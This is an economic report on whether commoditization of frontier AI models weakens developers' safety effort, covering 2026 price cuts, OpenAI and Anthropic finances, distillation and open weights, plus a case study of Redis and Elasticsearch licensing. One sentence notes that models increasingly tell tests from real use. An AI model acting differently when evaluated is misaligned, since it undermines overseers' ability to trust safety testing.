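# Does the commoditization of frontier AI models intensify the race between developers and reduce safety effort?

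## What commoditization means and how it could change safety effort

Commoditization occurs when rival products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. Corn and crude oil are the usual examples, since a buyer has little reason to care which farm or well a shipment came from. Analysts now apply the word to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily to develop these models and then sell access to them. If the models become interchangeable, their developers will probably earn less from each sale.

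Safety effort is the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer puts into making a model safe or checking that it is. Commoditization could reduce this effort by lowering profits, because a company short of money looks for cuts that its customers will not miss. Alternatively, it could make the race between developers less intense by shrinking the prize, the extra profit or power that a developer expects from being ahead of its rivals, so that each has less reason to hurry.

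In the autumn of 2026, AI companies were shifting from competing to build the best model to competing on cost, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026). In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), published the same day, Mills reported that insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers support for both answers. Gertz and Kilcrease expect companies in a wide-open market to be less willing to pay an "alignment tax", the cost of safety work that competitors may not be bearing. They also suggest that if cheap imitators quickly erode the leaders' advantage, the leaders will see little commercial reason to fund the next generation of models. They do not estimate which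 tendency is stronger, and they explicitly decline to argue that any one market structure is better or worse for national security.

### Three things that share the name

Some of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which covers at least three developments that can occur apart.

The simplest form of commoditization is price competition between equally good models. Kannegieter's *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (2025) describes a market in which no firm can sustain a performance advantage, so when one cuts its price, the others have to follow. This can happen without copying or free software if engineers at several well-funded companies keep pace with one another. Equal quality does not guarantee low prices, however. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, points out that profits are often high where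 only a few firms serve a market, because customers have few alternatives.

The developer of the best model can charge high prices for it only until rivals catch up. Prices at the top of the market can stay high despite rapid imitation, as long as each new leader can charge them for a few months. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes catching up cheaper, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported Chinese companies doing this with their models. Gertz and Kilcrease consider it unclear how much the imitators depend on distillation, so better defenses against it might extend the leaders' advantage by a lot or hardly at all.

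Another part of commoditization is the free availability of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The download may be free, but someone still has to pay for the computers that run the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which releases weights and also charges customers for hosting and running its models, much as cloud providers charged for running Redis, Elasticsearch and Docker, whose code was free to download. Open weights create a safety risk that low prices do not, because anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

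An open-weight model can also take customers from frontier models without matching their capabilities. Gertz and Kilcrease describe a possible split between a small market for the most advanced models, for uses such as scientific research, and a much larger market for cheap models that are "good enough" for ordinary work. Most users would then use commoditized AI, while the frontier, where new dangers tend to appear first, would stay expensive and exclusive.

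### How a developer earns and spends money

A developer earns money from subscriptions, usage fees from businesses, and sometimes advertising. It spends money on research (including many unsuccessful experiments), training (the long computation that produces a finished model), and serving (the computation that answers each request). It also pays for salaries, marketing and offices.

Safety work falls into several of these categories. Some of it is research, some is testing before release, and some is a serving cost, because filters screen requests and answers whenever somebody uses the model. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that such guardrails account for 5 to 16 percent of the computing cost of serving leading models.

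A company can sell a model for more than it costs to serve and still lose money. Suppose a developer collects 100 from its customers in a year and spends 60 on serving them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is 40 percent. If it also spends 30 on staff and marketing and 80 on researching and training its next model, it loses 70 that year.

Sevilla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated OpenAI's finances for the four months of 2025 in which GPT-5 was its leading model. Revenue comfortably exceeded the cost of serving models, and the company roughly broke even after salaries, marketing and administration but before research costs. The surplus over serving costs was well below what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because research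 spending can't be cleanly assigned to one model. Still, competition explains a good part of the shortfall, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Sevilla and colleagues liken frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which has to recover its cost before rivals or successors make it obsolete.

Much of a developer's loss therefore comes from choosing to spend on future models and computing power. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a company with a 50 percent gross margin. It could use half of its computers to serve customers, and the gross profit would pay for the other half, which do research. The company runs short of money only because it wants several times as much computing power next year and must do the research for next year's model now.

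So a fall in revenue does not automatically reduce safety effort. The developer can test less, but it can also race less or ask investors for more money. Google and Meta can draw on large businesses outside AI. Some developers may not be losing money at all. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the company profitable, excluding a large accounting loss on revalued notes.

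Some developers have goals besides profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This legal form leaves room for unprofitable safety work but does not specify how much the company should do.

### Three effects, often at the same time

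Under the budget effect, lower profits leave less money for safety. An AI developer that loses customers to a cheaper competitor might cut back on red-teaming, because customers would not notice the change. In red-teaming, people attack a model before release to find its weaknesses.

This effect depends on profits falling, and lower prices do not necessarily reduce profits. When the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled markets with cheaply trained models in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the tendency for people to use much more of something as it becomes cheaper. If use grows faster than prices fall, revenue rises. Kannegieter accepts that use will probably grow but doubts that today's leading developers will collect the gains, since value would move to the applications built on models and the hardware that runs them. The added revenue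 might therefore not go to the companies that do the safety work.

The prize effect is the change in how hard developers race when being ahead becomes worth more or less. If a courier company pays a large bonus to whichever rider arrives first, riders will jump red lights. If the company cuts the bonus, some of them will stop doing so. Similarly, a developer that expects imitators to catch up within weeks has less to gain from rushing.

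When a lead lasts only weeks, leading is less valuable, but delay can hurt a developer more, because a month of extra testing may use up the whole lead. Developers are also competing for more than sales of current models. Gertz and Kilcrease consider a case in which one laboratory's AI becomes able to improve itself, turning a small lead into domination of the market. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus bases the company's core business plan on this kind of self-improvement. Developers who expect such an outcome have reason to keep racing however cheap today's models become. A price war could even make them race harder if a decisive technical lead looks like the only way out of it.

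The market-share effect is a change in the average safety of the models in use that occurs when customers switch developers, even if no developer changes its own practices. Kannegieter observes that a laboratory's safeguards do good only if people run its models. Gertz and Kilcrease cite analyses, based on limited data, which suggest that Chinese models tend to have less developed safety standards than the leading American ones. If so, customers who switch to Chinese models to save money would lower the average. Customers could also switch to safer developers, for instance after a careless developer's product fails in public.

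Suppose a rival matches the leader's model at a fraction of the price. The leader loses revenue and shrinks its testing team. It also postpones its next model because another short lead would not repay the cost, which gives the smaller team six more months to finish its work. By then, a third of the leader's customers have moved to the rival, which screens nothing. The delay reduces the danger from the leader's next model, but the customers' move increases the danger from models already in use. Whether people are safer on balance depends on the size of each change, which can't be inferred from the cut to the leader's safety budget alone.

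### Safety for customers and safety for everyone else

The size of the budget effect depends on who benefits from the safety work. Customers notice some of it and will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with the public. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to train the chatbot further on its own data or pay the model's developer for a safer version. In Tsoy's economic model, competition between such agencies generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximize the industry's profits. The developer may still spend too little, because it cannot collect the full value of its improvements. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors of this kind, not catastrophic risks.

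Many of the people harmed in an AI catastrophe would be neither buyers nor sellers of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats harm to third parties as a market failure, in which companies have weaker incentives to prevent damage that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is sexual imagery that harms the person shown, who did not consent to it. A model that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would be a far graver case of the same problem.

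Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company cannot pay out more than it has, so its shareholders face no financial penalty for damage beyond that amount. In an opinion article, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks to people other than investors.

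Customers differ in what they demand. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses to be cautious, especially in regulated industries, and consumers to pay little attention to harms to others. Governments are more likely than other buyers to care about catastrophic risks, but they may also press developers to remove safeguards that hinder military or police work. A company that keeps a model for internal use has no outside customer to satisfy. Even a cautious business can struggle to act on its caution, because the model cards that developers publish with new models follow no common standard and are written mainly for specialists.

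The two kinds of safety overlap. Research that makes a model's behavior easier to understand helps both a bank that wants reliability and a public that wants powerful systems to stay under human control. But price pressure affects the two kinds differently. A seller can charge more for a reliable model, which offers a way out of commoditization. A filter against requests for weapons adds cost and sometimes blocks an innocent question, and few customers would pay extra for it. A price war could therefore improve how the product behaves for buyers while reducing the protection of outsiders.

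### Signs of a thinner safety margin

A developer's safety margin is the gap between the precautions it takes and the minimum needed to avoid serious harm. Nobody knows what that minimum is for a frontier model, so observers have to rely on indirect signs.

The most obvious sign of reduced safety effort is a fall in the money, staff or computing power that a developer gives to safety. But a growing company can spend more on safety every year while safety's share of its budget shrinks. The share matters more for work that grows with the company, such as checking each new product, while the total matters more for research, because one good result can apply to every product.

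Commercial pressure affects testing time more directly. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, so a more intense race should shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it. A shorter gap is weaker evidence of reduced safety effort if automated tools have made the tests faster. A long gap is also less reassuring than it used to be, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

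Release conditions are the rules for which test results should stop or restrict a release. Without changing its budget, a developer can weaken them by raising the level of danger that triggers a safeguard, making a promise depend on what rivals do, or dropping the promise.

The safety margin can also shrink while spending, testing time and release conditions stay the same, because more capable models need stronger precautions. A developer that repeats last year's tests on a more capable model this year has less room for error.

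## Prices, profits and imitation in the market for AI models

The budget effect occurs only if developers' profits fall, and the figures for 2026 are mixed. Developers cut prices repeatedly during the year. Yet in the first half, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, a high proportion even for a software company. OpenAI sells models of similar quality, and its losses in the third quarter exceeded its revenue.

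### The price war of 2026

Business customers usually pay for a model by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the developer bills for the tokens in the request and the response.

In the summer, companies trying to catch up put pressure on prices. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* lists three cheap releases within eight days. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rivaled Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some standard tests at a fraction of the price. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Opus 4.8 and was competitive on coding tests. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and was preparing to make its weights public, although the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is expensive to run.

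On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash at about 20 cents per million tokens, 74 percent less than the previous version. The figure comes from a research note by the bank Jefferies, which 李 summarizes for Chinese investors in *AI价格战愈演愈烈，入场壁垒也在下降*. SpaceX released its next model, Grok 4.7, on 21 September and promoted it as good value for money. According to Mills, newer releases eliminated much of its price advantage within 24 hours.

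Those releases came from the market leaders. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cost around 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, released two months earlier. Within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the promotional price of their predecessor, GPT-5.6. Both companies said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending company Ramp, instead attributed the lower prices to a price war that was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI. He said they were competing through cheaper models and outright price cuts on their most expensive ones.

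The price of a given level of capability is falling faster than these cuts suggest, because the new models are also better. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1, its flagship at the time. If Opus 5.5 is at least as good as Opus 5, the price of Opus 5's level of capability fell by at least 40 percent in two months. DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash beats its previous flagship on several benchmarks. However, developers choose which benchmarks to advertise, and a lower price per token may not save money if the model needs more tokens to finish the job.

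In its note of 16 September, Jefferies observed that the leading developers had not fully joined the price cutting and were using each new generation of their most capable models to justify higher prices. The bank suspected that they were partly trying to convince investors that intelligence commands a premium. The releases of 22 September weakened that observation, though they mostly made the tier just below the top cheaper. The headline of *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) puts the trade-off at 90 percent of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost.

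### What the developers earn

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50 percent more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to company documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in employee share pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including it, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

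Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, it made a profit in both quarters. These figures come from the company's own filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
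|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result as a share of revenue, second quarter | −150% | +19% |
| Adjusted operating result as a share of revenue, third quarter | −109% | +15% |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But this accounting difference is far too small to explain the gap in results. Falling prices can't explain it either, since the two companies face the same competitors. OpenAI spends much more relative to its sales, and did so before the price war. Its audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and were verified by the Financial Times, show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07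 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic still charges much more for its models than it spends running them. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). That implies a gross margin of about 85 percent, the same figure as in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin depends partly on which costs the company classes as serving customers, but it is far higher than sellers of commodities such as corn or crude oil would expect.

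Totals published by Sacra, a research firm for investors, imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months, several times the cost of serving customers. Much of the difference went into research and future models.

Price competition has begun to affect Anthropic's accounts, but only slightly. The company told investors that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is less than 4 percent of third-quarter sales. It attributes its lower profit margin mainly to a shortage of computing power, which it had to cover with about $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. However, the quarter ended eight days after the releases of 22 September, so these accounts reflect almost none of the effect of those releases.

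That effect could be large. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted costs were 85 cents per dollar of revenue, so a 15 percent fall in its average price would eliminate its adjusted profit if usage did not rise. Serving its models takes about 15 cents of each dollar, so greater efficiency there could offset only part of a 40 percent price cut. To keep revenue unchanged after such a cut, the company would need customers to use two-thirds more. Usage would have to double after a 50 percent cut and rise almost fourfold after a cut like DeepSeek's.

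So far usage has grown fast enough to offset lower prices. OpenAI's revenue rose by half in a quarter when it cut prices aggressively, though it also released better models that quarter, so the effect of the price cuts alone is unclear. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, told its clients that cheaper tokens were increasing total spending on AI, and the bank Morgan Stanley expected cheap Chinese models to add to the demand for computing. Both firms have clients who trade the shares in question.

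The publicly traded Chinese developers are much smaller. Wallstreetcn reported in August that MiniMax's annualized revenue had passed $800 million and that analysts expected its gross profit to improve in the second half of the year. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. A company of MiniMax's size can still push prices down, because the leaders have to respond to its prices even if few of their customers leave.

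### How imitators catch up

The open-weight lag is the time open-weight models take to match a level of capability first reached by a closed model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. No single number describes the lag well, because an open-weight model may match the leader's score on a coding test soon after release and still fail at jobs that take many hours. The lag also does not shrink steadily. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on who will profit from AI, Narayanan and Kapur recall the "DeepSeek moment", when open-weight models almost caught up with the frontier.

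Distillation shortens the lag by letting an imitator copy what a stronger model has already learned to do. The imitator starts with a reasonably capable model, often an open-weight one, and writes a large set of questions and tasks. It sends them to the stronger model and records the answers, including any visible reasoning. It then discards the wrong answers, which is easy for mathematics or code because a program can check them, and trains its own model to produce the rest. The imitator pays for the questions, the answers and a comparatively short training run, but avoids the extensive trial and error that the stronger model's developer may have paid for before its model could solve such problems.

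A model copied this way can be weak on tasks that the questions did not cover. The imitator also needs access to the stronger model, so it cannot start until the leader has released that model to at least some customers. A developer can slow the copying by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts, but Jefferies doubts that anyone can stop it completely.

Jefferies' best evidence that entering the market has become cheap is a list of 14 leading models from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Four newcomers joined it in September, from Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The Singaporean developer, Sapiens AI, had raised about $20 million in total, and the South Korean one, Motif Technologies, had raised $16.6 million in its latest funding round. But a developer can make the list without matching the leader, and the bank concludes that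 the gap between the cost of entering the market and the cost of having the best model is widening.

The value of a lead also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If the best models improve by *g* points a month on some scale and imitators are *L* months behind, the gap that customers notice is *g* × *L*. If models improve by two points a month and the lag is six months, the gap is 12 points. If progress slows to one point a month and the lag stays the same, the gap falls to six. Slower progress can therefore eliminate a leader's premium, which gives the leader a commercial reason to keep improving its models quickly.

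### Ways out of the "commodity trap"

Narayanan and Kapur expect profits from selling access to models to shrink in the long run. They rely on the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics about firms that sell identical products. If two developers can each produce a million tokens for $1 and both charge $3, either can take the whole market by charging $2.90. The other then drops to $2.80, and the cutting continues until both charge $1. At that price neither earns anything toward the cost of training its model, even though each has only one competitor.

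Real markets usually escape this result because products differ or customers find switching inconvenient. According to the essay, AI models come unusually close to the textbook conditions. The leading models score similarly on public benchmarks, their developers have similar costs, and routing software lets customers redirect requests from one model to another. Selling more would not make such a business viable. At a net profit margin of 5 percent, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year for five years to recover the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that forecasters expect it to invest in infrastructure. The upper revenue figure is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output.

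A firm can take the whole market with a lower price only if it has the capacity to serve everyone. This is one of the textbook conditions, and it plainly did not hold in 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra for computing power just to serve its existing customers. The essay acknowledges the shortage but predicts that it will end as companies build more data centers. If that is right, Anthropic's 85 percent gross margin reflects the shortage more than the lasting economics of the business, and the heaviest pressure on profits is still to come.

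Models with equal benchmark scores can also differ in ways that customers will pay for. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, may have to get 20 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, it completes about 82 percent of such tasks. At 95 percent per step, it completes only about 36 percent. A cheaper model with most of the flagship's capability is good enough to summarize a meeting, but for long tasks it may be worth much less than its score relative to the flagship's suggests.

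There is limited evidence on how readily customers switch between developers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts for multi-year commitments, which totaled about $10.8 billion by June, less than one quarter's revenue. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a weak run of models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressing users. That would mean customers respond to relative quality. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent that quarter, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the alternative possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation.

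Narayanan and Kapur think developers could earn durable profits from applications. ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are products built around models, and products are harder to switch than models. Over time, a customer's conversation history, uploaded documents and custom workflows accumulate inside the product. Employees get used to how it works and may lose some skill at working without it. Some users also grow attached to a model's personality, and their protests forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

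The most ambitious version of this strategy is the "digital worker", an agent that works in a company's teams and learns how the company operates. The essay cites Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major developer. An agent that holds much of an organization's unwritten knowledge would be very hard to replace, unless the customer had insisted on being able to move that knowledge elsewhere.

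This is still largely a forecast. OpenAI's store for customized chatbots failed, and Anthropic's plugins have created little lock-in. Established software companies, such as Salesforce and SAP, hold much of the data that would keep customers from switching. Microsoft and Google can bundle AI into office software that businesses already pay for. Telephone companies made a similar attempt to move beyond carrying other firms' traffic and failed, but IBM succeeded in turning itself from a hardware maker into a services company.

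The strategy would also change what developers race for. If customers tend to stay with a product, its developer can spend longer testing the next model without immediately losing them. But the same lock-in makes it more valuable to reach customers who haven't yet settled on a product before competitors do.

### Where the word fits

The commodity label fits best for ordinary work that businesses send through an API, such as sorting documents or drafting routine code. Several sellers offer models that are good enough, customers can switch quickly, and open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. Even for this work, the leading companies still charge well above their computing costs, so their margins are not yet as thin as those of a commodity business.

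The most capable models are commoditized only in the sense that competitors imitate them quickly. Open-weight models matter less to buyers of a new flagship model while they lag behind it, but they limit how long its developer can charge a premium.

Applications are the least like commodities, and OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on them to some degree. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic relied more on its API in early 2026, though Claude Code was growing fast. In theory, that left Anthropic more exposed to a price war, yet it had an adjusted profit and OpenAI did not. For now, how much each company chooses to spend on computing and research explains more of the difference in their profits than how interchangeable their models are.

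## Redis, Elasticsearch and Docker: who earned the money from open software

Some software companies faced a similar problem years before AI developers did. They gave their main product away, and much larger companies then built businesses on it. It is usually said that cloud providers such as Amazon, rather than the inventors, made the money from Redis, Elasticsearch and Docker.

Company accounts support only part of that story. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, had more than six times as much revenue in its 2026 financial year as in 2019, although Amazon sold a rival service throughout. Redis also grew. Docker did collapse, but mainly because competitors gave away the product it had planned to sell.

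### How a company earns money from free code

Anyone may read, change and redistribute an open-source program's code, and may charge for doing so. Giving the program away is cheap marketing for the company that writes it. Programmers can try it without asking for a budget, and their employers may later pay for something extra. Elastic's *10-K* (2019), its annual report to American regulators, says that potential customers are often already using the software when the sales team calls. But Elastic usually can't tell whether anyone is using a downloaded copy.

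The company then has to decide what extra to sell. Some companies sell technical support, but Elastic warns that this rewards the seller for writing poor software, since customers need less help when the software works well. Elastic chose to sell subscriptions that combine support with features missing from the free version.

A company can also sell a managed service, which is software that a cloud provider runs for customers for a fee. The provider rents out the servers, installs the database, backs up the data and replaces machines that fail, all of which customers would otherwise have to arrange themselves. The developer of the database can offer such a service, but under a permissive open-source license, so can Amazon, without having to pay the developer.

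Suppose a customer pays $100 for a hosted database, and the servers and their upkeep cost $50. The developer also spends $30 per customer on writing the software, so it keeps $20. A cloud provider that takes the code for free keeps $50. It could cut the price to $75 and still earn $25, while the developer would lose $5 at that price. The developer's position may be even worse, because it often rents its servers from the same cloud provider, and the rent includes that provider's profit.

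Convenience helps the cloud provider too. Its customers already have an account and receive a single bill, and they may not notice who wrote the program. In one extreme case, a major American company that had used Redis for years discovered that it had been paying Google for the software, according to Messick, who was speaking for Redis in ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*.

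Still, part of the cloud provider's fee pays for the work of keeping the free program running, which many customers could have done themselves but preferred to pay someone else to do. The developer objects to the rest of the fee, which the provider could charge only because somebody else had written a program worth hosting.

### Licenses aimed at cloud providers

Developers tried to recover some of that money by changing their licenses. The BSD and Apache licenses, which Redis and Elasticsearch originally used, require little more than keeping the copyright notices. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) is stricter. RedMonk's *OSS* explains that it extends an older rule about sharing code to programs that people use over a network. If a cloud provider modifies an AGPL program and sells access to it, the provider must offer users the modified code but can still keep all the revenue.

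The database company MongoDB went further in October 2018 with the Server Side Public License (SSPL). A company that sells an SSPL program as a service must publish all the code someone else would need to run the same service, including its software for management, monitoring, backup and hosting. To offer such a service, Amazon would have had to release much of the software behind its cloud. In practice, a provider in that position will either negotiate a paid license or stop using new versions of the program. Businesses that run the database only for themselves don't have to publish anything.

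The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has not approved the SSPL. Programmers therefore call programs under this license "source-available", meaning that anyone can read the code but some commercial uses are restricted.

A new license covers only new versions, so anyone can still use, sell and improve the last version released under the old one. A company that tightens its license therefore risks a fork, an independent version of a program started from a copy of its source code. A fork needs people who understand the code and money to pay them, and the large cloud providers had both.

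### Redis: a closed license, a fork and a return

Salvatore Sanfilippo, an Italian programmer, released Redis in 2009. The program is very fast because it keeps data in a computer's memory instead of on its disk. Websites use it for data they need instantly, such as the details of a visitor's current session.

The company now called Redis began in 2011 as Garantia Data, a start-up that hosted open-source databases. It opened its Redis service to the general public in February 2013, and Amazon added Redis to ElastiCache, its own managed service, that September. So at first both companies sold access to code that somebody else had written. Sanfilippo, who wrote the original program, joined the start-up only in 2015, after working on Redis at two other firms.

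Redis grew rapidly despite competition from Amazon. Redis (2018) announced that it was growing by more than 60 percent a year, and Redis (2019) reported the same for the financial year ending in January 2019. The company is private and did not publish the revenue behind these percentages.

In August 2018, the company behind Redis restricted the license on some of its add-on modules so that cloud providers could not sell them. It promised to keep the core program under the BSD license, but broke that promise on 20 March 2024. From version 7.4, users had to choose between the SSPL and the company's own license, which prohibits offering the program as a managed service. In the announcement, Redis (2024) said that it had paid for most of the program's development, while most commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, which "commoditize" that investment.

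Microsoft agreed to terms with Redis. It had already been selling a Redis service in partnership with the company, which receives a share of the revenue, according to the investor site Stock Analysis. This makes Microsoft a distributor as well as a competitor, so a developer can still earn money when a cloud provider makes the sale.

Other large companies chose to fork the program. On 28 March 2024, eight days after the announcement, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, introduced Valkey. Valkey started from Redis 7.2.4 and kept the BSD license. Its contributors included programmers from Amazon, Alibaba, Ericsson, Huawei and Tencent. Several of them had long worked on Redis itself, so the cloud companies had been contributing to the software as well as using it.

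Development appears to have sped up after the split. Valkey released version 8.0, which performed much better, within six months, and version 9.0 in October 2025 could spread a database across up to 2,000 servers. Redis added search and other features, previously distributed separately, to its main program, and Sanfilippo came back to the company in December 2024. Both projects released new versions in November 2026. The two teams duplicate some work because their programs do nearly the same job, but users can choose between two sets of improvements.

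In May 2025 Redis added the AGPL as a third license option, which made new versions open source again. It argued that the forks had created a "level playing field", because cloud providers now had to develop their own distinct products. It also claimed record growth since the license change. Chief executive Rowan Trollope admitted that the change had damaged relations with programmers, according to Globes' *Redis to lay off 80 in Israel*.

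Redis (2026) announced in January that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $300 million. It had 12,000 paying customers, up from more than 8,000 in 2021. But its valuation barely changed between 2021, when investors valued it at a little over $2 billion, and April 2024, when Calcalist reported a private share sale at about the same level. Many software companies lost value over those three years, so it is hard to say how much cloud competition held Redis back.

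In July 2026 Redis cut about 200 jobs, roughly 15 percent of its staff if Calcalist's *Israeli unicorn Redis cuts dozens of jobs* is right that it employed about 1,300 people. The cuts fell most heavily on research and development. Trollope (2026), in *CEO Rowan Trollope's organizational announcement to Redis employees*, attributed them to changes AI is making in how people write software and to a need to focus on fewer projects. A chief executive has reasons not to blame competitors in such a letter. But the cuts came almost 13 years after Amazon entered the market, and after a period of growth, so they are weak evidence that cloud providers deprived the company of revenue.

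Nobody outside the cloud companies can work out who earned the most from Redis. When ITPro asked about the effects of the license change, Messick replied that the more relevant question was how much Amazon and Google earn from reselling Redis, which neither company publishes. Amazon probably earned a great deal, given how widely customers use ElastiCache, but we don't know how much of that money would otherwise have gone to Redis.

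### Elasticsearch: growth alongside Amazon

Elasticsearch searches large collections of text and records. Online shops use it for product search, and engineers use it to search server logs. Shay Banon released it in 2010 and co-founded the company now called Elastic two years later. Amazon began selling a managed version called Amazon Elasticsearch Service in October 2015.

Amazon's use of the Elasticsearch name also caused trouble for Elastic. In 2019 Elastic had to explain to investors that Amazon's service was separate from its own Elasticsearch Service, that it had no partnership with Amazon, and that Amazon's customers got none of its proprietary features. It listed Amazon among its principal competitors.

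Elastic sold those proprietary features by subscription. In March 2019 Amazon released Open Distro for Elasticsearch, a free package that combined the open-source code with Amazon's own substitutes for some of these features, such as alerts and access controls. Two months later, Elastic made its basic security features free. Amazon's competition now put pressure on Elastic's subscription business as well as its hosting, since Elastic could no longer charge for a feature that Amazon gave away.

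In January 2021 Elastic announced that it would let users choose between the SSPL and its own license for new versions of Elasticsearch. Neither license would let Amazon offer those versions as a managed service on the same terms as before. Amazon responded by forking the last open version as OpenSearch, and released version 1.0 that July. It then renamed its managed service after the fork.

Elastic is the most useful of these cases because it has published accounts since its shares began trading in October 2018. The table gives its revenue for financial years ending in April. The 2020 figure is calculated from the growth rate Elastic reported a year later.

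| Year to April | Revenue | Growth | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $272 million | 70% | Amazon released Open Distro |
| 2020 | about $428 million | about 57% | |
| 2021 | $609 million | 42% | Elastic changed its license |
| 2022 | $862 million | 42% | Amazon released OpenSearch 1.0 |
| 2025 | $1,483 million | 17% | Elastic added an open license |
| 2026 | $1,739 million | 17% | |

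Elastic's revenue rose by 70 percent in a year when Amazon had already been selling its own version of Elasticsearch for more than three years. Growth then slowed, as it usually does when a young company gets bigger. The license change had no obvious effect on growth, which was 42 percent both in the year of the change and in the first full year afterwards. Growth might have dropped further under the old license, or some customers may have left for OpenSearch because they disliked the new one, but we can't tell from total revenue whether either happened.

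Elastic had complained about managed services, but its own became its main business. Its cloud revenue was $51 million in the last quarter of the 2021 financial year, about 29 percent of total revenue. By the quarter that ended in October 2026, it had reached $254 million, or 51 percent, according to Quartr's *Q2 2027 earnings summary*. Elastic runs this service on other companies' clouds, including Amazon's, so those companies earn money from it too.

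Profits came much later than revenue. Elastic lost $102 million in the 2019 financial year, almost twice as much as the year before. It still had an operating loss of $33 million in 2026, despite a gross margin of 76 percent. The $368 million of net income it reported that year came from a one-time tax benefit of about $435 million. In the October quarter it finally made an operating profit of $22 million, or 4.4 percent of revenue.

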